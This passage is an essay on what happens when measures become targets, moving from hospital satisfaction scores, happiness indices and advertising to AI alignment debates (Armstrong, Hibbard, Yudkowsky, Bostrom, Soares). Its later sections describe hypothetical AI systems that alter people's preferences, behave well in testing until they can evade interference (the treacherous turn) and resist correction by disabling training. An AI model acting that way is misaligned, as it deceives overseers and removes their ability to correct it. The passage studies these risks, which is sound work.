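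Patients' satisfaction may not depend much on pain. *Impact of opioid-free analgesia on pain severity and patient satisfaction after discharge* followed 4,273 surgical patients in 25 countries. Those who went home with opioids typically spent 20% of the next week in severe pain, compared with 10% for the others, and adjusting for differences between the groups did not remove the gap. Yet the median patient in both groups rated the pain treatment 90 out of 100. Doctors probably gave opioids to the people they expected to suffer most, so the figures do not show that the drugs were useless, but they do suggest that prescribing opioids would do little to raise a hospital's satisfaction scores.

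Doctors may still have tried to raise satisfaction scores by prescribing opioids, though the evidence comes mostly from doctors themselves. Time cites a 2014 survey in which more than 48% of doctors said that satisfaction questions had led them to prescribe narcotics inappropriately. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinical perspectives on hospitals’ role in the opioid epidemic* also named the payment policy as an influence, along with an earlier campaign to treat pain as a "fifth vital sign". Doctors can report motives that insurance databases don't record, but they were also explaining their own part in the epidemic and had a motive to blame a government survey.

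One study suggests that hospitals responded to the money. Marginal Revolution's *How well did Medicare pay-for-performance work?* (2021) quotes a paper by Liu, Gauri and Jindal, who compared matched groups over several years and found that pain management was the only satisfaction measure that improved because of the payments. Either extra opioids or nurses answering the call button sooner could explain the improvement. Liu and colleagues worried that dropping pain management from the formula would weaken the one part of the scheme that had worked.

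The Medicare agency, CMS, had already stopped tying payments to the questions about pain. In November 2016 it said there was "no empirical evidence of such an effect" on prescribing, but that it wanted to remove any financial pressure clinicians might feel (CMS, 2016). This was a reasonable precaution if the payments did little good, since even a small rise in addiction would outweigh their benefit. A coalition of pain-medicine societies disagreed, warning that removing the questions could bring back a time when doctors left pain untreated, according to the trade publication McKnight's.

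The agency also rewrote the questions to ask how often staff had talked with patients about how much pain they had and how to treat it. A hospital can raise that score by having staff talk with patients more, which is much harder to overdo than giving morphine. But a patient who was in pain throughout their stay could still give top marks if staff had talked with them about it often. CMS later proposed to remove these questions as well, starting with patients discharged in October 2019.

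### Do satisfied patients die sooner?

Critics of satisfaction scores often cite *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton et al., 2012), which used a national survey of 51,946 American adults and tracked deaths among most of them. The most satisfied quarter of patients spent about 9% more on prescription drugs than the least satisfied quarter. They also had a 26% higher risk of death, after adjustment for age, income, chronic illness, self-rated health and earlier use of medical care.

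Illness could also explain the association between satisfaction and death. People who are seriously ill see their doctors often, may come to value them and are more likely to die. A count of chronic diseases captures only part of how ill someone is. When Fenton and colleagues left out the patients in the worst health, the association grew stronger, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But they did not trace any deaths to unnecessary treatment. They also did not study rewards, so their result cannot show what happens when doctors are paid for satisfaction.

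Other studies, including several that Berkovich mentions, have found that satisfied patients do better. In the Philadelphia practices, doctors whose patients were up to date with colonoscopies had higher satisfaction scores. This may be because patients who like their doctor follow advice, or because those who ignore advice leave. Taken together, the studies suggest that satisfaction is a weak guide to health in either direction, so it is a poor basis for large rewards.

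### Happiness as a target for governments

A government that made national happiness its goal would face the same temptations as a hospital, and it would often also control the survey. Frey and Gallus (2013) argue in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy* that average life satisfaction may be a trustworthy measure today but would stop being one as soon as a government made it its main aim. They expect that both the people answering the survey and the government would then distort the results.

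Respondents would begin to use their answers as votes. A left-wing person under a right-wing government could claim to be less happy than she is, and a supporter of the government could claim to be happier. Nobody can check how happy they really are, so they would face no penalty for lying except perhaps guilt.

Frey and Gallus point out that the direction of the error depends on who exaggerates and by how much. Suppose 45% of people support the government and add half a point to their ratings, while 35% oppose it and subtract a full point. The average is then 0.125 points too low. If the opposition wins the next election and the two groups swap roles, the average becomes 0.275 points too low. Reported happiness has fallen by 0.15 points, although nobody's life has changed.

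*Losing Hurts* (Pierce, Rogers and Snyder, 2016) found that supporters of the losing side in the 2012 American presidential election reported much less happiness immediately afterwards. The effect faded within about a week, which looks more like real disappointment than a plan to embarrass the president. But nobody had told these people that their answers would decide his future, so the study cannot rule out what Frey and Gallus predict.

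The second distortion comes from the government itself. *Political economy of happiness* (Frey and Gallus, 2013) sorts a government's possible reactions into desirable, dubious and illegitimate. Reducing unemployment is desirable because it raises the index by making people happier. Deleting the answers of unhappy people, or inventing happy ones, is plainly illegitimate. Most of the options lie between these, and a government can use them at every stage of a survey.

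Before the interviews start, a government can influence the news, hold the survey in spring or choose the order of the questions. The economist Angus Deaton found that Americans rated their lives about 0.6 points lower on a ladder from 0 to 10 if interviewers asked about politics first. The polling company had not intended this, but a government could deliberately raise its score by moving the political questions to the end.

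An organisation paid for happier survey answers can choose whom to count. It might leave out prisoners or immigrants, or its interviewers might call back only some of the people who fail to answer. Imagine a survey of 1,000 people, of whom 800 rate their lives at 7 and 200, in districts with high unemployment, at 5. The true average is 6.6. If interviewers give up on half of those 200, the average of the remaining 900 people is about 6.8, even though nobody has falsified an answer.

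If the results still disappoint, officials can discard very low answers as unserious, or announce that a different measure of happiness is scientifically superior. Frey and Gallus also list handing out a pill that makes people feel better. Unlike the other tricks, the pill would leave the survey accurate, because people really would feel happier.

As evidence that governments might manipulate a happiness index, Frey and Gallus point to how governments have treated other statistics. Argentina reported inflation of 9.7% when the real figure was said to be close to 24%, and Greece misreported its deficit. They think a happiness index would be more tempting to manipulate, because voters would watch a single number, and easier to falsify, because nobody can check a reported feeling against records. But they give no example of a government manipulating a happiness index, or of citizens answering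 a happiness survey strategically.

Defenders of wellbeing policy can point out that the argument assumes a government is judged solely by one happiness figure, and that no large democracy has adopted such a test. Britain has asked people about their life satisfaction since 2011, but its statistical office answers to an authority that reports to Parliament, and ministers do not run the survey. Frey and Gallus themselves suggest an independent body, modelled on a central bank. International surveys such as the Gallup World Poll provide a further check, because a government that doctored its own figures would have to explain why the others had not moved.

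Defenders of an official index could add that politicians already gain when people are more satisfied. *Happiness and Voting* (Ward, 2020) studied four decades of European elections and found that national life satisfaction predicted governing parties' share of the vote better than the usual economic indicators did. But voters respond to their own lives, which a minister cannot improve by changing the data. An official index would matter most to voters who judged the government by the published number instead.

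Frey and Gallus predict that a happiness index "can no longer be trusted" once it becomes a goal. They have shown that such an index could be manipulated, and Deaton's result shows how easily, but there are no known cases. That is only mild evidence against the prediction, since governments have had little reason to cheat on a figure that does not decide whether they stay in power. Frey and Gallus conclude that governments should improve the conditions in which people pursue happiness rather than try to maximise it.

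In a 2020 paper, Daniel Benjamin, Kristen Cooper, Ori Heffetz and Miles Kimball called on governments to collect data on self-reported wellbeing, but argued that these measures were not yet ready to compete with traditional economic indicators. One reason is that a single question leaves out things people care about. Kimball has connected this with Goodhart's law, because a government rewarded for life satisfaction alone could neglect those things even if every respondent told the truth and independent statisticians kept officials away from the data. The four economists would therefore combine many aspects of wellbeing in one index and use people's stated choices to decide how much each counts.

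## What do advertisers' claims show about judging by appearance?

Advertisers can write their own praise and choose whichever words sell most, whereas a hospital that wants better survey scores has to influence what its patients say.

Suppose an agency drafts twenty slogans for a mattress, of which four are true. It shows them all to groups of shoppers and prints the one that makes the most shoppers want to buy. If shoppers can't tell the true slogans from the false ones, the printed slogan has a 20% chance of being true, the same as one picked at random. Its appearance on a billboard is evidence only that it persuades people. The real odds may be worse than 20%, because a false slogan can promise whatever shoppers most want to hear, while a true one can promise only what the mattress can deliver. This can happen even if the agency is honest, since it may believe all twenty slogans.

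### Promises that nobody can test

The law rules out some false slogans, mainly those that somebody could check. American regulators expect an advertiser to have evidence for a factual claim before publishing it, so "nine out of ten users fall asleep faster" requires a study. They generally allow puffery without evidence, on the ground that ordinary buyers don't take it seriously. Puffery is the lawyers' term for vague or obviously exaggerated praise, such as "the happiest nights of your life".

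An advertising boast can become legally binding if it includes a specific promise. In the 1890s the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company in London offered £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its inhaler as directed. When Louisa Carlill caught it and asked for the money, the company said the offer was a mere puff. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 1892, partly because the advertisement said the company had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show it was sincere.

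This distinction protects buyers from specific lies, but it also encourages advertisers to make claims about happiness. Advertisers can be penalised for a false claim about sleep but usually not for one about joy, so an agency that thinks the two are equally persuasive will choose joy. Companies would be unlikely to pay for such slogans if they had no effect. But to police them, a court would have to decide whether a mattress had made its owner happy, and which account of happiness to use.

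### What buyers can learn anyway

Some economists think advertisements are useful to buyers even when the words are empty. Nelson (1974), in *Advertising as Information*, separates qualities that buyers can check before they pay, such as the style of a dress, from those they discover only through use, such as the taste of tinned tuna. A shop gains little by lying about a dress, because customers will see it before they buy. It can still exaggerate slightly, since someone who has already made the trip may settle for less than the advertisement promised.

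Buyers of tuna or medicine can punish a lie only by not buying again. Nelson argues that this is enough to make claims about a product's function trustworthy. Calling Pepto-Bismol a stomach remedy attracts people with upset stomachs and turns away people with athlete's foot, so the maker does best if it does treat stomachs. But buyers learn nothing from the claim that it is the "most soothing" remedy, because the maker of the least soothing one would say the same.

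Nelson thinks the mere fact that a brand advertises helps buyers. Suppose a company must spend £3 on advertising to persuade one person to try its tuna, and it earns £1 a tin before that cost. If the tuna is good, the customer buys ten tins and the company gains £7. If it is bad, she buys one and the company loses £2. Only the good brand can afford to advertise, so an advertisement showing only the brand's name would still be informative. Nelson adds that efficient companies, which can offer more for the money, gain most from expanding and so advertise more.

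His evidence for the theory is thin. In three issues of *Life* magazine from March 1972, he found six brands that advertised being the largest in their class and none that advertised a lower rank. He took this as support for the idea that the best-selling brands are better value. But the advertisements would look the same if shoppers simply followed the crowd.

Sellers of good products may also prove their quality. Suppose five companies make batteries that last 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 hours, and each can publish an independent test at no cost. If none did, buyers would expect 30 hours from any battery, so the two best companies gain by publishing. Buyers then expect 20 hours from the companies that stay silent, which gives the 30-hour company a reason to publish. The 20-hour company then has the same reason, and only the 10-hour company has nothing to gain. Sanford Grossman applied this reasoning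 to product quality in 1981. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2009) examines what sellers withhold and how rational buyers respond.

The argument requires that sellers can prove their claims cheaply and that buyers take a lack of proof as a bad sign. Both conditions are realistic for batteries. But no laboratory can certify that a car will make its owner happy, so buyers can't infer anything from the lack of a certificate.

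### Profiting from weakness

The Nobel Prize-winning economists Akerlof and Shiller draw a much darker picture of the same markets in *Phishing for Phools* (2015). They argue that sellers will exploit buyers' ignorance and psychological weaknesses as long as there is profit in it. They call this phishing and define it, in a passage Kling quotes in *Phools and Their Money*, as getting people to do things that serve the "phisherman" and not the target. A review in The New York Review of Books stresses that they don't blame malice. If dieters can't resist the smell of warm cinnamon rolls and one bakery declines to rent the shop beside the station entrance, another will rent it. A World Bank blog post lists some of the weaknesses Akerlof and Shiller have in mind, including the wish to be liked and the dislike of losses.

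Tabarrok, in *A Phool and His Money*, found Akerlof and Shiller's book disappointing and its main points familiar, though familiar points can still be right. Kling was left with more questions than answers. Competition among bakeries selects for whatever sells, much as the agency's test did with slogans. But competition also rewards companies whose customers are glad of their purchase later, if customers can tell which companies those are, and this is a difficulty for Akerlof and Shiller's argument.

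Whether buyers can tell if a claim is true depends on the product. According to a working paper from the Federal Trade Commission, personal experience works best for cheap, frequently bought goods with no hidden risks to health or safety. Tuna usually fits this description, but mattresses don't. People buy them so rarely that the maker loses little when a disappointed customer doesn't return, although reviews can help. Someone who takes vitamin pills for years and stays well still doesn't know whether the pills did anything. Economists call such products credence goods, because buyers have to take their quality on trust even after using them.

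Repeat purchases can even favour harmful products. If the tuna in Nelson's argument were a habit-forming drug, a harmful brand might sell ten packets to each customer, making its advertising very profitable. The soothing syrups sold for babies were cheap and frequently bought, but the buyer experienced only the baby's quiet, not the harm.

Most promises of happiness are hard for the buyer to check, like the claims for the vitamin pills. A man who buys a new car knows how he feels a year later, but not how he would have felt if he had kept his old car and the money.

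### Advertising and life satisfaction in Europe

Even accurate advertisements could make people less happy if they create wants faster than people can satisfy them. *Advertising as a Major Source of Human Dissatisfaction* (Michel, Sovinsky and colleagues, 2019) looked for this effect in surveys of slightly over 900,000 people in 27 European countries between 1980 and 2011. Respondents rated their life satisfaction on a four-point scale. The researchers matched these ratings with each country's advertising spending and compared each country with itself over time, allowing for changes common to all countries. They also adjusted for national income, unemployment, and respondents' age, education, marriage and work.

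Life satisfaction tended to fall in the years after advertising spending rose. Michel and colleagues measured spending in logarithms, so their coefficient of −0.097 implies that doubling spending would lower average satisfaction by about 0.07 points, rather than the 0.09 they estimate. A fall of 0.07 is about two fifths of the difference in satisfaction associated with being married, and a little under a fifth of that associated with being unemployed.

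The researchers do not claim to have shown that advertising caused the fall. They found that satisfaction did not predict later advertising spending, which counts against the idea that discontented countries attract advertisers. However, when they split the period in two and looked only at countries that had not gone through a transition from communism, none of the estimates was statistically significant, though they stayed negative and of similar size. Only newspaper and magazine advertising had a clear negative link with satisfaction. The estimate for television was positive, though not significantly so, which is odd if advertising works by stirring up desires.

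The spending figures look unreliable too. They put advertising at 2.1% of national income in Croatia and 0.006% in neighbouring Slovenia. A constant undercount would not matter when comparing the same country over time, but a change in what the figures covered would. The data also end before online advertising became dominant. The study justifies further research, but it can't settle whether advertising makes people less satisfied. Even if advertising does lower the satisfaction people report, they may feel as they did before and be judging their lives against a higher standard.

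### Advertising that doctors took for advice

Buyers can at least discount a claim when they know a seller is behind it. Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can AI Distort Human Capital?*, studied a case in which the audience did not know a seller was involved. Practice Fusion, an American company, supplied doctors with patient-record software. In 2016 Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, agreed to pay Practice Fusion about $1 million to add reminders about pain.

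The reminders ran from July 2016 until spring 2019 and appeared more than 230 million times. They prompted doctors to record how much pain a patient was in. If the score was four or higher twice within four months, or the patient had chronic pain, the software offered a menu of treatments. The menu looked to doctors like neutral medical guidance, but it included extended-release opioids, Purdue's speciality, even for patients whose pain was not severe or not chronic.

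Li and Zhou compared 6,244 doctors who had adopted the software in 2011 with doctors in the same areas and specialties who used other products. Before 2016, the two groups' prescriptions of long-acting opioids to Medicare patients followed similar trends. While the reminders were running, the Practice Fusion doctors' prescriptions for these drugs rose by 5.9% relative to the other group's. The difference was 11.6% in the three years from 2019, when the company removed the reminders. The Practice Fusion doctors' prescriptions for short-acting opioids, antibiotics and antipsychotics, which the reminders did not promote, did not increase significantly.

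Li and Zhou conclude that doctors had formed a habit. But the prescribing may also have persisted because patients who had started on long-acting opioids stayed on them, even if the doctors hadn't changed. Purdue had also openly given some doctors meals and other benefits until 2019. After it stopped, those doctors prescribed fewer long-acting opioids than the control group, which counts against the patient explanation because their patients could have become dependent too. Li and Zhou think these doctors responded differently because they knew they were dealing with a drug company. But doctors with public ties to Purdue also had more reason to distance themselves from it as its reputation collapsed.

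### Choosing a future by how good it looks

Purdue and Practice Fusion set out to influence doctors, but Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued that appearances can mislead without anyone intending it, because a thorough enough search for what looks best will find something misleading. In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), he imagines a search through possible futures for humanity. A person inspects each future in whatever ways they can think of, and the search selects the one that impresses them most.

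Armstrong describes two kinds of future that an inspector could choose by mistake. A siren world looks irresistible but conceals terrible suffering. He first imagines an evil AI designing one, then points out that such a world is possible even if nobody designs it, so an unlimited search would find it. A marketing world is the future that best impresses the inspector. It has no hidden horror built in, but it may be bad in any respect the inspector doesn't notice. Adding more tests changes which futures are chosen, but they will still be the ones that are best at passing the tests.

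Good futures may be far more common than convincing fakes, since a world of miserable people would need a vast apparatus to hide their misery. Armstrong accepts this possibility but argues that a wide enough search would still select a fake. Suppose one future in a million is good and scores 90 with the inspector, while one in ten billion is a marketing world and scores 99. A random search through ten million futures should find about ten good ones, with only a 0.1% chance of including a marketing world. A search through a trillion should find about a million good futures and a hundred marketing worlds, and the marketing worlds will have the highest scores. Armstrong therefore recommends searching less widely, or accepting a future that is good enough.

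His example assumes that the fakes are rare as well as impressive. One reader of the post suggested that futures run by an AI with slightly wrong goals might look like marketing worlds and be quite common. In that case, picking at random from the acceptable futures would be dangerous too.

Another reader objected that a future chosen for its looks need not be worse than other acceptable futures. If looks and quality were unrelated among the acceptable futures, the most impressive one would on average be as good as the rest. Armstrong answered that appearances use up resources, just as a world with as many bananas as possible probably has no apples. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about attributes that a proxy leaves out relies on the same reasoning, which works only where looking good and being good compete for resources.

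A third objection is that they seldom compete, because the things people value are connected. If engineers ask for a fast, efficient and durable car and forget to mention aerodynamics, they still won't get one shaped like a brick. Similarly, a society with excellent education and real freedom would probably have little crime, even if nobody asked for that. Armstrong replied that the search is for a future that convinces the inspector, and that an AI can make people more convincing the more it controls how they look and behave.

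The car example is persuasive because engineers can measure speed on a track, where a brick would fail. An inspector of futures has no comparable test for happiness. Making people happier probably does make a world look happier, up to a point. But happy people also get bored, complain about the weather and sit with blank faces on trains, so a world of puppets who beam all day would look happier than a world of contented people. A search for the highest score would therefore select the puppets if they were possible. The objection would succeed if controlling people so completely were impossible, or if the inspector could reliably recognise it.

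Years later, a reader asked Armstrong whether it would be enough to carefully model what people value and how uncertain they are about it, instead of limiting the search. He largely agreed, but thought some restraint on optimisation might still be useful.

Readers also doubted that anyone could search through whole futures, since no computer could simulate them. Armstrong replied that people might face a smaller version of the problem if an AI showed them a plan's expected consequences and asked for their approval. They would have to judge the plan before living with it, and unlike someone who buys a bad tin of tuna, they might not be able to choose differently next time.

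## What would a powerful AI do if happiness were its only goal?

In Armstrong's thought experiment, a person still approves or rejects each future. A machine with happiness as its goal would make that choice itself, so it would need a way to tell whether people were happy. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made an early concrete proposal for how it could tell.

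### A machine that reads faces

Hibbard began with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. He thought any such laws would be ambiguous, and he feared that a highly intelligent machine would search them for loopholes. He wanted machines to love people instead. Engineers would first train a simple program to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then use this program as the source of reward for a far more intelligent machine, which would learn to do whatever made people happy. Hibbard foresaw that a machine that maximised average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people, so he preferred the model of a mother who values each of her children and helps whichever one needs it most.

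In a draft book chapter five years later, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at a small institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, used the proposal as an example of technical failure. He asked whether the program would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category as a smiling human. If it did, a powerful enough machine might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces, which are much easier to make than happy people.

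In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called it contradictory to imagine a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face. In an email, Hibbard (2006) argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, they could also build a program that recognised happiness better than people do. He had also changed his proposal in 2004 so that the machine would keep learning what happiness looks like, guided by whether people agreed with it.

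Yudkowsky (2006) replied a week later and developed the reply in *Magical Categories*, a 2008 blog post. Any difference between two pictures is enough to tell them apart, but it does not settle which of them counts as a smile. Most people would say the Mona Lisa is smiling, although they know she is made of paint. A machine could likewise know every difference between a molecular smiley and a human face and still count both as smiles.

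Training examples leave the question open too. A picture made of four black or white pixels can take 16 forms, and there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways to sort those forms into smiles and non-smiles. If a trainer labels ten of the forms, 64 of those ways still fit every label. More intelligence does not reduce that number, though knowing what the trainer wants would. Yudkowsky makes the same point about pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, which have an unimaginably large number of possible categories.

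He illustrates it with a story that he admits may not be true. Army researchers trained a program to spot camouflaged tanks, and it passed every test on photographs they had held back from training. It then failed when the Pentagon tried it. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the program had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

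Programs do learn to recognise cats from examples, although the arithmetic alone would make all such learning look hopeless. They can do this because they are more likely to learn some categories than others, and those categories often match ours on ordinary pictures. The danger in Hibbard's proposal is that the match may fail for things nobody has photographed, and a machine searching for the highest score would have a reason to make those things.

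Yudkowsky thought the 2004 version had the same fault. A machine that learns what happiness is from people's agreement might count tiny loudspeakers chirping "Good job!" as agreement. Hibbard asked him to attack a stronger version. Its machine recognises emotions as accurately as any human, counts the dead as maximally unhappy so that it has no reason to kill anyone, gains nothing from just increasing the number of people, and gives unhappiness extra weight. It also learns what makes each person happy in the long run and how people affect one another. Yudkowsky dismissed these additions as rearranging deckchairs on the Titanic. He did not explain what was wrong with them, but Hibbard himself later found a gap they share.

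### The error that Hibbard conceded

Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, still rejected the argument about smiley faces but admitted a different mistake. In a later version of his idea, the machine would value people's long-term life satisfaction. He now accepted that such a machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He credited Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey with describing the general problem for machines that learn from rewards.

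Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, predicts that Hibbard's machine would build huge numbers of cheap mechanical puppets imitating happy people. He adds in a footnote that Hibbard has acknowledged this flaw, but Hibbard's note is about a different objection, that the machine would change real people, who would then actually be satisfied.

Suppose a machine's score is the rating that a woman will give her life next year. She loves the sea but lives far inland, and would now say 5. The machine could find her a job and a house on the coast, and she would then say 8. It could also alter her brain so that she stops caring about the sea and adores her present flat, and she would then say 10. The second plan scores higher and may well be cheaper. Her answer would be sincere and correctly recorded under either plan.

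A perfect detector of happiness would therefore not help. Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* states the problem formally. The machine's score is the value that a future person places on their future life, and the machine gets equal credit whether it raises that value by improving the life or by changing how the person values it. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard attributes the problem to people being part of the environment that the machine can alter. He accepts there that his original proposal had the same weakness, since a machine rewarded for expressions of happiness could alter people to make them express more of it. It might also create new people who are easier to please than existing people.

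Hibbard later proposed judging future lives by the values people have now. The woman, judging by her present values, would not give the inland flat a 10. But people also change in ways they welcome, and Hibbard thought it would be a catastrophe if machines kept serving values that humanity had outgrown.

The goal would have to specify which changes the AI may make, and "make people happy" does not. Amartya Sen's examples of people who had learned to want little raise the same difficulty. But hardship lowers people's hopes by accident, whereas an optimiser would lower them whenever that raised its score.

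The machine could also succeed without operating on anyone. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) considers the objection that human drives are too deeply rooted in our genes for persuasion or manipulation to change. It partly agrees about needs such as food and shelter. But it argues that people's psychological needs protect only the feeling of control over their lives, which a machine could supply while taking away the control itself. The paper calls this outcome domestication and treats it as an existential risk. It compares this to social media, which partly meets people's need for company in a simplified form that is not good for them overall. The comparison is loose, because nobody designed social media to make people happy, but it suggests how people could adapt to a simpler life without being forced.

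### From smiles to electrodes

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the broader problem "perverse instantiation", which occurs when a machine achieves its stated goal in a way that its programmers neither foresaw nor wanted. John Danaher's summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) describes Bostrom's series of goals, each meant to improve on the one before.

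| Goal | How the machine achieves it | What it takes happiness to be |
|---|---|---|
| Make us smile | It paralyses our faces in a permanent smile | A visible sign |
| Make us smile without interfering directly with our facial muscles | It stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles | The same visible sign |
| Make us happy | It puts electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres | Pleasure |

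Paralysing faces exploits the assumption that only outward behaviour matters. No philosopher defends that as a theory of happiness, but anyone who uses a camera to measure happiness relies on it. The added condition about facial muscles rules out one method but leaves the assumption in place, so the machine finds another.

The electrodes would satisfy a hedonistic definition of happiness, because they are supposed to produce real pleasure. Bostrom adds that they would be inefficient. A machine could instead copy people's minds into a computer, record one minute of drugged ecstasy and replay it endlessly at high speed. An optimiser that follows Bentham would favour this, provided that the copies count as "us" and each replay counts as more pleasure.

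The machine would act differently under other theories of happiness. If its goal were life satisfaction, it would lower people's standards, as in Hibbard's concession. If its goal were to satisfy desires, it would use something like Parfit's imaginary drug.

Soares describes a similar chain of repairs to Hibbard's proposal. If the machine makes puppets, its designers can require that the emotions come from real humans. The machine might then drug people, and if the designers forbid drugs, it might stimulate people's pleasure centres directly. Each rule blocks one route to a higher score, but the machine keeps looking for others. Soares thinks it unwise to build such a machine even if its designers expect it to find none.

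He uses geometry to explain why the results would be so extreme. He plots every possible world by how many human-shaped objects in it look happy, how large those objects are on average, and how much they matter morally. In ordinary life, nearly everything that looks like a happy human is about two metres tall and matters a great deal. Hibbard's goal depends only on the number. A figure one tenth as tall needs only a thousandth of the material, so a machine with a limited supply would make its figures as small as it could, and the smallest objects that can imitate a smile don't matter morally. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later proved a general result of this sort for attributes that compete for resources.

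Soares also gives a real example of a search finding an unexpected solution. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used a program that imitates evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the resulting circuits instead used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. The program did not need to be intelligent to find this solution, because it was trying designs in the physical world, which offered more possibilities than the designers had considered.

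Stories about wishes that go wrong are much older. *Superintelligence 12*, notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, mentions genies, King Midas and *With Folded Hands*, a 1947 story in which robots built to serve people and guard them from harm end up operating on the brains of those who are unhappy under their care. One member of the group noted that Bostrom's machine has no wish to trick anyone, whereas genies in stories often try to trick the person who made the wish. The machine pursues the goal as written and ignores everything the goal leaves out.

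### Fake happiness, altered people and real pleasure

These examples contain three different failures, which call for different remedies.

The machine can raise the detector's score without making anyone happier, as with molecular smileys, puppets and paralysed faces. Everyone can agree this is a failure whatever they think happiness is, and better measurement would reduce it. Soares warns that people may not think of the training examples they need. Someone training a machine on cases of happy and suffering humans could easily forget to include a mechanical doll that says it is happy, because it seems too obvious that the doll doesn't count.

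The machine can also change the person, as it did with the woman who loved the sea. Her satisfaction is real, so a better detector would only confirm that the plan had worked. Whether this counts as a failure depends on which changes to a person are acceptable, and people disagree about that even when no machine is involved.

Finally, the machine can produce real pleasure while depriving people of everything else they value. If the electrodes leave a man's opinions unchanged, he still thinks that his children and his work matter more than pleasure, but he no longer sees his children or does any work. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* argues against asking a superintelligence to maximise pleasure, using a version of Nozick's experience machine in which scientists offer overwhelming pleasure for the rest of a very long life. It also relies on evidence that the brain separates wanting something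 from liking it, so people can want things for reasons other than the pleasure they bring. This undermines the claim that people only ever want pleasure, but it does not refute a hedonist who says that only pleasure is good for people, whatever they want.

A committed hedonist could therefore say that a machine that created a world of endless bliss had succeeded. Kelly Inglis's study of constant bliss for everyone suggests that few people agree. But if the hedonist is right, everyone else's objections are mistaken.

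One plan can fail in more than one of these ways. Electrodes might make people crave more stimulation while giving them very little enjoyment. A machine that measured pleasure by how eagerly people asked for more would then overestimate their pleasure, and they would also lose the rest of their lives to the stimulation.

### What the argument assumes

A machine built to make people happy would produce extreme outcomes, such as putting electrodes in their brains, only if it always preferred a higher score, had the power to do almost anything and kept the same goal throughout. Critics have disputed all three assumptions.

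Members of the reading group objected to the idea of a machine that maximises a single quantity. They argued that people have many goals and settle for what is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Another member replied that human minds are messy products of evolution and that a designer could still give a machine one thing to maximise. Both can be right, since such a machine could be possible even if sensible designers might not build it.

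Bostrom doubts that a modest target would be enough. A machine told to make a million paperclips can never be completely certain it has made them, so it may keep making more, or build enormous computers to check its count. Its designers could tell it to stop once it is 95% sure, but Bostrom replies that nothing guarantees it would reach 95% by a method people would find reasonable. Danaher, in the IEET summary, says he doesn't know what to make of this, because it is hard to decide how far-fetched a possibility must be before we can ignore it.

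One reader proposed telling the machine to make ten paperclips without killing anyone or otherwise disrupting normal life. He argued that a machine that couldn't understand the condition couldn't understand the request for paperclips either. That is a good answer for paperclips but harder to apply to happiness, because a machine that left most people's lives as they were would have done very little to make them happier.

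A fixed target for happiness would at least remove the incentive to go to extremes. Suppose the machine must bring everyone to 7 out of 10. Friends and decent jobs would meet the target, but so would electrodes, and the machine would no longer have a reason to prefer either. If it then picks whichever method takes the least effort, it will favour electrodes again. Soares nevertheless considers limited optimisation a promising subject for research.

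The assumption of great power matters because a weak machine could get smiles only by pleasing people. *Magical Categories* points out that Hibbard's machine would therefore seem to work well during testing. Even if it classified smiles exactly as its programmers did, it might start wiring people's faces into permanent smiles once it could. A reader of the post added that a machine that could plan that far ahead would place very little value on the few smiles it earned during testing. Its main reason to behave well would be to keep its programmers from interfering before it could produce vastly more. Bostrom calls this change of behaviour a treacherous turn. The idea makes good behaviour weak evidence of good goals, but Danaher notes that accepting it has a drawback, because it becomes hard to learn anything from tests.

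Bostrom also assumes that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. If several machines of similar ability kept one another in check, or if progress were slow enough for people to respond, a single bad goal would do less damage. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom *Superintelligence 12* quotes, doubts that a clever machine would want to take over. He thinks people who fear this are attributing the psychology of dominant human males to intelligence. But Bostrom's machine would seek control only because control helps it produce more smiles, so it doesn't need to enjoy power. Pinker's remark that being smart is different from wanting something supports Bostrom's premise that a machine can be highly intelligent without having good goals.

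The three failures also require different amounts of power. Filling the galaxy with smileys would require technology that nobody has, and giving everyone electrodes would require control over billions of people. Changing what people want can require much less power. A machine that talks to someone every day could encourage her to expect less from her friends, or steer her towards whatever pleasures are easiest to provide.

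The last assumption is that the goal stays fixed. If people could correct the goal when they saw the first puppet, the puppets would be a nuisance rather than a catastrophe. Soares explains why a machine might resist correction. If it rates a world full of puppets highly and predicts that more training would lower this rating, it has a reason to disable the training, because by its current standards the training would lead to a worse world. In 2015 he knew of no complete design for a machine that would accept correction. Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, instead expects an intelligent machine to notice such an incoherence in its design and change itself for the better.

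A machine that accepts correction will be corrected only if somebody wants to correct it. People would object to puppets and paralysed faces if they were free to speak, but the woman who has stopped caring about the sea would not object to what the machine did to her. If it had treated everyone the same way, nobody would ask it to stop.

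## Would an intelligent machine not know what we meant?

Drugging everyone is such an obviously bad way to make people happy that it is hard to imagine a superintelligence choosing it. Bill Hibbard made a similar point about molecular smileys. The computer scientist Richard Loosemore generalised the point, arguing that such scenarios are self-contradictory.

### Too clever to be so stupid

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) begins with a remark by the psychologist Gary Marcus that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put us all on a dopamine drip. Loosemore thinks no machine could be intelligent enough to be unstoppable and still believe that benevolence required this.

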